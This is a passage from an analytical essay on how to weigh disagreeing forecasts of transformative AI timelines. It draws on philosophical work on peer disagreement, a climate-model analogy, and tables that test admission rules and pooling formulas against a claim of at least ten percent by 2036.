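Someone who expects transformative AI soon could use circular reasoning to dismiss a panel of superforecasters. Suppose the panel gives lower probabilities than she does on twenty questions about the 2040s, and each time she decides that the panel is probably further off than she is. She ends up confident that superforecasters underestimate AI, although none of the questions has an answer yet. A skeptic who compared his opinions with those of AI safety researchers in the same way could become equally sure that they exaggerate. Both need evidence that doesn't come from comparing opinions, such as the results of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

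Elga's own rule is that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you thought, before considering the disputed question, you would be to be right if you disagreed in those circumstances. If you already thought that your friend judges badly in hot weather and would be the mistaken one in 80 percent of hot-weather disagreements, you may be 80 percent confident that you are right when you disagree on a hot day.

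Repeated disagreement can also be informative if you start with a good reason to trust yourself more than the other person. Christensen imagines that 99 percent of almanacs are right 98 percent of the time, while the rest come from a publisher that did no research and are right 1 percent of the time. A woman knows who published her almanac, which gives her excellent evidence that it is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no question, she should be only about 60 percent confident in her own almanac's answer. After three contradictions, assuming independent errors, she can be more than 99 percent sure that the stranger has a bad almanac. A timeline forecaster would need a similar reason, other than her timeline, to trust herself more than those who disagree with her.

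### When the surrounding questions are disputed too

Dispute-independence is easiest to apply when a question isn't tied to other disputed questions, as with an arithmetic problem. Elga contrasts this with the case of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and what role rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has grounds for expecting Beth to be wrong about abortion even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it.

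Beth could object that Ann should also set aside all the related questions. Elga replies that this would remove so much of Ann's moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. She might still respect Beth's mathematics, but she would have no view about whether mathematical skill makes anyone better at ethics. Dispute-independence would then give her no guidance.

Christensen is less sure that nothing would be left, since Ann would still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks that the pressure to compromise should fade gradually as a disagreement widens, rather than vanish at some point. He proposes that people move toward an opponent's view to the extent that they have strong independent evidence of the opponent's reliability. A rule that made them move whenever they lacked independent evidence that they were more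 reliable would require large concessions to a man in a foil hat who disputes nearly everything, because little undisputed evidence would remain for judging him.

Disagreements about AI timelines are also tied to disagreements about related questions, though less thoroughly than Ann and Beth's. People who disagree about the date often disagree about whether benchmark scores reflect useful work, how much AI speeds up AI research, whether economic growth can accelerate sharply, and how far the history of other technologies applies. An economist who rejects explosive growth and someone with short timelines who accepts it may each distrust the other's forecast for that reason.

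But the two sides accept the same scoring rules and the same results of resolved questions, and they can find arithmetic mistakes in each other's models. The *AI 2027* forecasters paid titotal for his criticisms, which suggests that they share some standards with him. The two sides agree most about how to judge forecasts of next year's benchmarks, and less as the questions move toward the 2030s.

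Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that criteria like Goldman's can give a novice a neutral starting point. He grants that people use them and that they are the right kind of criteria, but argues that applying them to a lasting dispute takes expertise in the disputed field. A novice who counts agreement among experts has to know how much those experts should rely on one another, which varies by field. A novice who checks track records has to know which past successes are relevant, and the experts may dispute that too. Levy concludes that the criteria help people extend their existing trust to new sources, but do little for anyone who does not yet know whom to trust.

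Levy is right about relevance, which is the unresolved point in the argument over superforecasters. Anyone can see that superforecasters gave low probabilities to several benchmark results, but deciding what this implies for the 2030s requires a view about AI. Levy's argument is less convincing about the results themselves, because a novice can learn that an AI system achieved a gold-level score without understanding the mathematics.

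A lack of neutral ground also supports the ten percent claim less than it may seem to. It might allow Karnofsky to keep his own estimate when a skeptic disagrees, but "no credible method gives less than ten percent" is a claim about which methods other people may reasonably use. If Karnofsky and the skeptic each judge the other from their own outlook, both may be reasonable in keeping their views, but neither has shown a third person that the other's method is not credible.

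### When an answer can discredit its source

Sometimes an answer is so bad that it rightly lowers one's opinion of whoever gave it. If a trusted weather forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga would conclude that the forecaster is crazy rather than expect eggplants. In another of his examples, two friends calculate a share of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend may stick with $28, because before doing the sum she would have expected that if one of the two answers struck her as utterly insane, it would probably be wrong.

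The reply works only for answers that are absurd by standards outside the dispute. Davidson used it when he rejected Laplace's rule because it implied an even chance of AGI in the first year of research. That implication was about 1956, so judging it absurd didn't depend on anyone's view of 2036. Rejecting the rule removed a high forecast of 20 percent. The Reddit user who started the *AI 2027* model from a horizon of nanoseconds exposed the same kind of absurdity.

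By that standard, a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036 is not an eggplant forecast. Even Karnofsky and Cotra allowed for estimates as low as 1 or 2 percent.

A subtler objection comes from a case that Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving described in 2013 and that Christensen (2018) discusses at length in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*. A student is taking a mathematics test that sometimes includes decoy answers, which look right at first. She is about to choose C on a question about dice when she notices that C counts the number 2 twice, so she chooses A. Her equally able friend says C. The student may surely conclude that her friend fell for the decoy. Arsenault and Irving argue that she is using her own reasoning about the disputed question to dismiss his answer, and that this is legitimate because the reasoning explains his mistake.

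Christensen answers by changing the test so that it also includes double decoys, which are correct answers that look like decoys. In this version, the friend has been right in half of such disagreements. The student's mathematical reasoning is the same, but she may no longer dismiss her friend. So in the original case, she was entitled to dismiss him because people in her position, who notice a decoy on that test, are usually right.

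Both sides in the timelines debate have a specific, plausible explanation for why the other side's forecasts are wrong. People with short timelines can attribute a low forecast to a habit of expecting slow change, as Sempere does. Skeptics can attribute a high one to enthusiasm for test scores that don't carry over to real work. Christensen's modified test also requires some record of how often people who offered the explanation turned out to be right, and none exists for the arrival of transformative AI.

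Errol Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, rejects the principle more directly. In his main example, you live at 10 Maple Street and keep getting mail for a former tenant called Adams. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, believes that Adams lives there. You may obviously discount her belief. Christensen would let you do so on the ground that you have more evidence than she does. Lord finds it bizarre that you may cite having more evidence but not the evidence itself, which is that you live there and Adams does not.

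Lord goes further by imagining a roommate who has seen everything you have and still thinks that Adams lives in the apartment. Lord thinks your evidence about the apartment is enough to dismiss the roommate, and you need not investigate whether he is drunk. Christensen replies with the case of two weather forecasters who have equally good records and the same data but disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. If citing the data were enough to dismiss a colleague, each forecaster could dismiss the other, which neither should do.

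Christensen's argument is stronger for timelines, because timeline forecasters resemble the meteorologists more than the tenants. Lord's cases depend on evidence that practically settles the question. He also says his argument does not refute the view that people should often compromise with equally qualified opponents, and he leaves open how strong someone's reasons must be to dismiss those opponents. Karnofsky called his own estimate only moderately robust, so even someone who accepts Lord's criticism would have trouble using it to dismiss an informed skeptic. Priscilla's situation is still a useful comparison for a base-rate formula, which accounts for how long AGI has failed to arrive but for little of what researchers have built.

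A defender can also argue for letting criteria and verdicts correct each other. People usually revise a rule that leads to a verdict they can't accept, and revise a verdict when a well-supported rule goes against it. The philosopher John Rawls called the result of this process reflective equilibrium. Christensen describes a related tension in self-criticism, where people must assess their beliefs without assuming those beliefs are correct, but can only use their other beliefs to do so.

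Someone can adjust a criterion after seeing its results without reasoning in a circle, as Davidson did with Laplace's rule. The adjustment becomes circular when they hold the disputed verdict fixed and change only the criteria. For example, someone who drops track record because it favors the skeptics, then drops transparency for the same reason, is choosing criteria to fit the ten percent figure. Testing a criterion on other technologies would help guard against this. If it would have excluded the best forecasts of hydrogen prices, it needs changing, regardless of its effect on AI forecasts.

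### The climate models that ran hot

Some of the latest generation of climate models, known as CMIP6, gave suspiciously high values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Of these models, 18 percent had a sensitivity above 5°C, and more than a quarter exceeded the highest value in the previous generation. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem in *Climate simulations* (2022) and urged researchers to stop treating every model as equally believable. They explained their reasoning in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022).

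Their case against the hot models rested on evidence rather than a dislike of high numbers. The hottest models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested had trouble simulating the last ice age. A 2020 review had also estimated climate sensitivity from temperature records, evidence about the distant past and studies of physical processes. It found a 90 percent chance that the true value lay between 2.2 and 4.9°C.

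For studies of likely outcomes, Hausfather and colleagues proposed screening models by how much they warm while carbon dioxide is still rising. Researchers would keep only those between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, considers likely. This drops about 40 percent of the models, including any that warm too little. The panel's adjusted projections show 0.2 to 0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the simple average of all the models, depending on the emissions scenario.

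Climate scientists could discount the hot models for their answers without circular reasoning because they had other evidence about the same quantity. Forecasters have no such measurement of the date of transformative AI. Excluding the 4 percent estimate because it disagrees with the survey of AI researchers and with biological anchors would only be judging it by rival forecasts, like judging the hot models by the cooler ones without checking measured temperatures.

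Forecasters can at least test parts of a method, such as an assumed growth rate, against outside evidence. They can also check what the method would have predicted for something that has since happened. Failing either test is a reason to change the input or give the method less weight, though it may not show what the right date is.

The climate scientists did not want to discard the hot models, either. Carbon Brief's article puts the remaining chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5 percent and recommends hot models for studying such unlikely but dangerous outcomes. It also points out that a model that is wrong about the pace of warming can still be informative about other things, such as future drought in the American Southwest, which has little to do with the model's sensitivity. Researchers can keep all the models by comparing their results at 2°C of warming, regardless of when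 each one reaches it. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected even to this limited proposal in a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

### Waiting for experts to agree

Accepting only what a consensus of experts supports seems to avoid the need to judge individual methods. Karnofsky describes a skeptic who finds the talk of transformative AI too wild, notices that it resembles self-delusion, and doesn't trust herself to assess the arguments. She wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

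Karnofsky sympathizes with most of this argument but rejects its last step, that people should ignore hypotheses that lack a robust consensus. If everyone did that, he doesn't see how any hypothesis, including a true one, could become accepted. He recalls people telling GiveWell, which he cofounded, that it could not hold every idea to the standard of randomized trials, because some of the best opportunities would not meet it. He agreed, and suggests asking when any given standard of evidence would fail and how bad that would be. For example, if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not yet exist, waiting decades for the field to form would be a serious mistake.

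The skeptic has a good answer. A fringe hypothesis can gain acceptance if a few specialists investigate it while everyone else waits. If one in fifty fringe hypotheses turns out to be true, outsiders who dismiss them all will be right 98 percent of the time, and they will hear about the true one once the specialists have done their work. Karnofsky's argument shows that someone should study short timelines before there is a consensus, but not that an outsider should believe them.

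He could reply that the outsider may hear too late, but that is a reason to prepare for something unlikely, not to consider it more likely.

The argument also applies to low forecasts. If the absence of a consensus doesn't disqualify Karnofsky's estimate, it can't disqualify Davidson's 4 percent calculation or the superforecasters' figures either. Requiring a consensus would at least be even-handed, since it would exclude them all.

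### Testing three exclusions

These arguments suggest three tests for anyone who wants to exclude a method:

- Would the people who propose the rule keep it if it removed forecasts on their own side?
- Did someone fix the rule before seeing which methods it would remove?
- Does the rule rest on evidence that both sides accept?

The climate screen passes the first test because it removes models that are too cool as well as too hot. It does less well on the second because Hausfather and colleagues proposed it after the hot models had appeared, but temperature records and ice-age evidence make up for that. Strong outside evidence can justify a late rule, but proposing a rule early does not make it sound if it depends on the disputed answer.

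Some people would exclude the superforecasters of 2022 because they underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The evidence is good, since nobody disputes the results and the Forecasting Research Institute chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. But a rule against underestimating progress can't exclude anyone for overestimating it. An even-handed rule would exclude people for large errors in either direction, which would also count against the *AI 2027* model, whose time horizon for the end of 2026 was at least ten times too long. A strict cutoff could also exclude the tournament's experts. They gave the Olympiad result an 8.6 percent chance, so a ten percent minimum would remove them along with the superforecasters.

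Nobody set a cutoff for exclusion in advance, or decided how much more the four AI questions should count than the other 34. People also dispute what benchmark results imply about transformative AI. The record therefore justifies trusting the superforecasters' 2022 timelines less than the experts', but not giving them zero weight. It is also a poor reason to discount what superforecasters say in 2026, when they expect much more from AI.

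Critics object that base-rate methods ignore what AI can already do. Davidson acknowledges this, and anyone could see it from how the methods work, without knowing that his answer was low. The requirement to use all of one's evidence is also much older than this dispute. The objection passes the first test if its supporters apply the same requirement to the version of Davidson's model based on computing power, which gave 15 percent while ignoring what the computing had achieved. They would also have to apply it to a bare extrapolation of time horizons, which ignores how often people have predicted human-level AI too early.

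However, the requirement to use all the evidence applies to a final judgment, and a base rate can be one part of that judgment. Davidson's overall estimate for AGI by 2036, assuming none by 2025, was 4.6 percent. To raise it to ten percent, the evidence he left out would have to be about 2.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Someone who accepts the base rate will end up at ten percent or higher if they think recent progress is at least that strong as evidence, and below ten percent if they think it is weaker. The objection therefore rules out using the 4.6 percent as a finished forecast, but not as a starting point.

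Skeptics sometimes want to exclude models because they come from a community that expects transformative AI soon. Part of the evidence for applying this rule is neutral, since forecasters' employers and funders are a matter of record. But the rule defines the community by its expectations, so it relies on the answer in dispute. Defining the community by funding instead would work against the skeptic. In Karnofsky's 2021 table, dropping the reports that Open Philanthropy produced would remove Davidson's 8 percent along with Cotra's estimate, and leave the survey of AI researchers, which has the highest figure of the three. A skeptic who then wanted to make an exception for Davidson would fail the first test.

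Shared funding and arguments can justify giving a model less weight, but excluding it requires a fault in the model itself. For example, titotal's objections to the *AI 2027* model concerned its equations and code rather than its authors' connections.

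## How the ten percent claim fares under different admission rules

Testing an admission rule requires an up-to-date list of forecasts, and the high ones have risen considerably since Karnofsky's 2021 table. The most quoted forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting website Metaculus and AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, and each is for a different milestone.

### High forecasts at the end of 2026

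In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave three forecasters' estimates of when an automated coder would arrive. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90 percent to 80 percent because the higher figure felt too confident. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

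Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised by a total rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so much of the change in their dates depends on a very uncertain measurement.

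The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Allowing for a slowdown would not easily bring the forecast below ten percent. If we start from the lowest figure, 35 percent, the chance of a slowdown that delays this AI until after 2036 would have to exceed 71 percent.

Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page from early 2026 shows about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of August 2032 for the first publicly announced general AI system. If that date is the median, the forecasters collectively gave at least even odds of such a system by the mid-2030s.

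AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, more than any other in the series. It asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. A straight line between them gives about 28 percent by 2036. A newer wave surveyed researchers in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

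Survey figures like these depend on analysts' judgment. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. AI Impacts also worded the question in two ways, asking some people for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability and others for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. If the results from the two wordings lie equally far on either side of the combined curve, the wording that produces later dates would still give 13 to 18 percent by 2036.

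### Eight methods against four criteria

A record here means past forecasts about nearer developments in AI. Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In the 2024 survey, for example, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

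Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this result favors a position he had already taken. But he also reports that his own benchmark forecasts were too low.

The AI Futures Project's record has improved since its first grading. That grading put progress at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the project raised this to about 75 percent in July. It has also erred in both directions, expecting much longer time horizons than METR has measured and much less acceleration from AI than METR now estimates.

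The table marks eight methods. Each percentage is the source's forecast, roughly converted to the end of 2036, or a lower bound where the source gives an earlier date.

| Method, milestone and figure | Record on nearer AI questions | Community independence | Explicit assumptions | Transparent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors: AGI, about 5% | Unscored | Partly: an Open Philanthropy report that shares few inputs with other models | Yes: a short formula | Yes: Davidson explains each choice |
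| Ten-step model: AI that does nearly all valuable work, under 0.4% | Unscored | Partly: an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, with its own arguments | Mostly: clear numbers, some vague events | Yes: the forecasters answered critics in public |
| 2022 superforecasters: AGI, about 7% | Scored: far too slow | Yes: selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments | No | Partly: team summaries, but no link to the numbers |
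| 2026 expert panel: AGI, 12–16% | Scored: too slow | Mostly: several professions | No | Partly: published questions, but a median hides the reasons |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers: high-level machine intelligence, about 28% | Scored: a later wave was decades too slow on mathematics | Mostly: thousands of published researchers | No | No: dates without reasons |
| Biological anchors: transformative AI, about 20% | Unscored, apart from some inputs | No: an Open Philanthropy report at the center of the debate | Yes: adjustable inputs | Yes: a long written defense |
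| Metaculus: general AI system, over 50% | Scored: strong in general, unclear on distant AI questions | Partly: open to all, but its users draw on the same models | No | No: nobody has to explain a forecast |
| AI Futures Model: AI that automates white-collar work, at least 35% | Scored: errors in both directions | No: its authors are prominent in the short-timelines community | Yes: published equations | Yes: detailed updates and corrections |

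Some of these marks are debatable. The independence column is based on who made the forecast and which arguments they used. A rule based on funding would produce very different marks, because at least seven of the eight methods have some connection to Open Philanthropy, including all three that give less than ten percent.

The next table counts "yes" and "mostly" as meeting a criterion. For track record, it asks only that someone has scored the method's forecasts.

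| Rule | Methods left | Lowest figure | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all | All eight | Under 0.4% | False |
| Require a record | 2022 superforecasters, 2026 panel, survey, Metaculus, AI Futures Model | About 7% | False |
| Require community independence | 2022 superforecasters, 2026 panel, survey | About 7% | False |
| Require explicit assumptions | Semi-informative priors, ten-step model, biological anchors, AI Futures Model | Under 0.4% | False |
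| Require transparency | The same four as for explicit assumptions | Under 0.4% | False |
| Require all four | None | None | True, but empty |

None of the four criteria alone makes the strict reading true. A defender could fairly exclude the ten-step model because it forecasts something much harder than transformative AI. But Davidson's 5 percent would remain wherever the ten-step model now gives the lowest figure.

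No method meets all four criteria, even if "partly" counts as meeting one. Every method with explicit assumptions either has no scored record or comes from the short-timelines community. The claim that every admitted method gives at least ten percent is then true only because there are no admitted methods, and the claim that every admitted method gives less than ten percent is true for the same reason.

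If a method must have a record and either explicit assumptions or transparency, only the AI Futures Model qualifies. The strict reading of the ten percent claim is then true and not vacuous, but it reflects only one group's opinion.

Of the four criteria, the best one for defending the ten percent claim requires a method to have a good record, not just a scored one. This excludes the 2022 superforecasters, who did worse on AI than the experts in the same tournament. The lowest estimate from the four remaining methods with a record is about 12 percent, so the strict reading of the claim holds. However, this result depends on four closely linked questions and on a cutoff that nobody set in advance.

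### How much weight the high forecasts need

Under the pooled reading, nobody has to exclude a method to defend or attack the claim. Suppose a low method gives probability *L*, a high one gives *H*, and the high one gets weight *w*. Their linear average is *wH* + (1 − *w*)*L*. Setting this equal to 0.10 gives the smallest weight on the high method that keeps the claim true:

*w* = (0.10 − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

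If the low method gives 3 percent and the high one 30 percent, the weight *w* that the high method needs for the average to reach 10 percent is 0.07/0.27, or about 26 percent. Someone who trusts the low method almost three times as much as the high one should therefore still accept the claim.

The geometric mean of odds is a stricter test. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a forecast of 3 percent has odds of about 0.031 and a forecast of 30 percent has odds of about 0.43. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of these two numbers, about 0.115, which is a probability of 10.3 percent. The linear average of the same forecasts is 16.5 percent. With unequal weights, each forecast's odds are raised to the power of its weight before multiplying.

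| Low method | High method | Weight needed on the high one, linear average | Weight needed, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 13% | 22% |
| 3% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| 3% | 30% | 26% | 49% |
| 1% | 30% | 31% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 33% | 78% |

The geometric mean gives extreme forecasts far more influence than the linear mean does. Lowering the low method's figure from 3 percent to 0.1 percent barely changes the linear threshold, but it raises the geometric threshold from about half to more than three quarters. If a method with any positive weight gives zero, the geometric pool is also zero.

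Epoch AI used both formulas in its review of published timelines. For explicit models, which start from different assumptions, it treated each model's weight as the chance that its assumptions are right. It then took a linear average by multiplying each model's forecast by its weight and adding the results. For people's forecasts, which already reflect everything they know, it used the geometric mean of odds because it regarded that as the best practice for combining forecasters.

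That division makes sense, but the dispute over the ten percent claim involves both kinds. Davidson's formula leaves out most of what is known about AI, while the 2026 panel's forecasts are supposed to include it. The linear average is safer here because one overconfident model can't determine the result. Ord also favors it in his Forethought essay, where he suggests that a reader could do a lot worse than mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which is the same as taking their linear average at every date.

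### Eight people, five models

Epoch AI's review also shows how much people can disagree about weights. Eight staff members each assigned weights to biological anchors, semi-informative priors, the insights-based model, the brain emulation model and the phase-transition model. The weights measure trust in the models, so the results are not the staff's own timelines.

The table applies each person's weights to the five models' published probabilities. The models' 2036 figures are linear interpolations between their probabilities for 2030 and 2050.

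| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | Weight on semi-informative priors | Pooled chance by 2050 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 15% | 38% | 16% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% | 41% | 17% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 5 | 14% | 43% | 16% | 8% |
| 6 | 68% | 14% | 35% | 15% |
| 7 | 49% | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% | 28% | 13% |

Respondent 3's figure for 2050 is about two and a half times Respondent 5's, although both used the same five forecasts. Nearly all of the difference comes from how much each trusts biological anchors, the only one of the five forecasts that gives more than ten percent by 2036.

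Seven of the eight respondents are above ten percent in 2036. Respondent 5 would be too if they raised the weight on biological anchors from 14 percent to about 27 percent and reduced the other weights in proportion. With the geometric mean of odds, the same seven remain above ten percent, although Respondent 4 has only about 10.2 percent. The pooled reading was therefore fairly secure for this group even before the progress of the past four years. The strict reading failed for all eight because they all gave some weight to both semi-informative priors and the phase-transition model.

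The review's other list contained people's judgments, from Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety, Cotra, Karnofsky and a 2022 survey of AI researchers. All five were above ten percent by 2030, so no choice of weights or formula could have brought their combined forecast below it. Karnofsky's figure of 24 percent for 2030 is doubtful, because Epoch AI read it off a curve fitted to what he had said about 2060 and 2100, and ignored his "more than 10%" for 2036.

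The choice of who to list had more effect. The list omitted the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, who gave AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Adding them with a sixth of the total weight would have lowered the pooled figure for 2030 from 25 to about 16 percent.

### Requiring current evidence

People who reject the low forecasts often have a different complaint from any of the four criteria, which is that the forecasts are out of date or ignore what AI can already do. As an admission rule, this could have two parts:

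- Someone made or recalculated the forecast within the past year.
- The forecast would have been different if AI systems had performed much better or much worse in recent years.

The rule doesn't refer to short or long timelines, and anyone can apply it without deciding how close transformative AI is. A rule such as "The method must recognize how fast AI is advancing" would be biased because it assumes part of the answer.

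This rule changes the list more than any of the four criteria. It excludes all three methods that give low figures. The superforecasters' 2022 forecast and the ten-step model are too old. Someone could recalculate Davidson's formula today, but it would still fail the second condition because it ignores what AI can do. The rule also excludes biological anchors and the 2023 survey, which give high figures but are too old.

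The 2026 panel, Metaculus and the AI Futures Model remain, and the strict reading holds. But the margin is small, because the median estimate among the panel's superforecasters may be just under 10 percent, depending on how the probability is spread over the years. If those superforecasters are counted as a separate method, the strict reading may not hold.

The rule does not appear to have been designed to produce this result. It removes forecasts on both sides, and nobody disputes when they were published. It would have favored a later date at the end of 2025, when the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that gave a later date for a superhuman coder. If progress stalled for two years, the rule would remove the high forecasts of 2026 and keep those made after the stall.

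The length of the window is harder to defend. With a limit of six months instead of twelve, the panel's spring forecast and the early 2026 Metaculus estimate would both be too old, and only the AI Futures Model would remain.

Requiring current evidence also conflicts with requiring independence, because forecasters who follow the latest results mostly follow the same ones. METR's measurements influence both the panel and the AI Futures Model. If people are reading too much into those measurements, a rule that requires forecasters to consider them will admit several forecasts with the same error. Giving some weight to Davidson's formula protects against that error, even though the formula fails the rule.

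The rule excludes certain methods but not low answers. A skeptic could start from Davidson's 4.6 percent, argue that progress in 2026 is only weak evidence about 2036, and publish a forecast of 7 percent. That forecast would meet both conditions and refute the strict reading.

### Capability or economic growth

Most of the high forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but whether a capability forecast reaches ten percent can depend on how the question is worded. Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave the full automation of labor a 10 percent chance by 2037, which puts the figure for 2036 just under ten percent. The comparable figure for high-level machine intelligence is about 28 percent. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later dates partly to economic deployment, but slow adoption can't explain the gap under AI Impacts' definition, which counts labor as fully automated once machines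 "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply.

The closest match to transformative AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI's impact by 2040. Experts gave a 35 percent chance, and superforecasters 31.5 percent, that the impact would be at least as large as agriculture's. If those chances are spread evenly over the years, or build up steadily from zero, the chance by the end of 2036 is 18 to 25 percent for experts and 17 to 23 percent for superforecasters. These are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, so the typical panelist's estimate may be lower. Still, they support the ten percent claim better than any forecast of AGI does, because respondents judged the size of the change itself.

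Defining transformative AI as rapid economic growth makes the claim much harder to defend. Take the 2022 follow-up survey's threshold of world growth above 15 percent in a year. If only very capable AI could cause such growth, its probability is the chance of that AI arriving by 2036 multiplied by the chance that the growth follows by then. Reaching ten percent requires the following chances that growth follows:

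| Forecast of capable AI by 2036 | Chance that growth must follow by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 7% (2022 superforecasters) | Impossible |
| 16% (2026 panel, upper figure) | 63% |
| 28% (2023 survey) | 36% |
| 35% (AI Futures Model, lower bound) | 29% |
| 50% (Metaculus, lower bound) | 20% |

Economists doubt that growth would follow so quickly. In the 2026 growth survey, they expected growth of only around 4 percent a year in the United States even with rapid AI progress. The record so far doesn't count against them. Todd found that over the same eighteen months in which most forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong, the common expectation of no large effect on output or employment was right. That was easy to forecast over so short a period, but a rule that excludes superforecasters for their errors on benchmarks has no similar basis for excluding their forecasts of growth.

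The weight required for the high forecast depends heavily on how often growth follows capable AI. With forecasts of 3 and 30 percent for capable AI, the high one must get at least 26 percent of the weight for a linear average to reach ten percent. If growth follows capable AI half the time, the forecasts for growth are 1.5 and 15 percent, and the required weight rises to 63 percent. If growth follows a third of the time, the forecasts are 1 and 10 percent, and the ten percent claim holds only if the high méthod gets all the weight.
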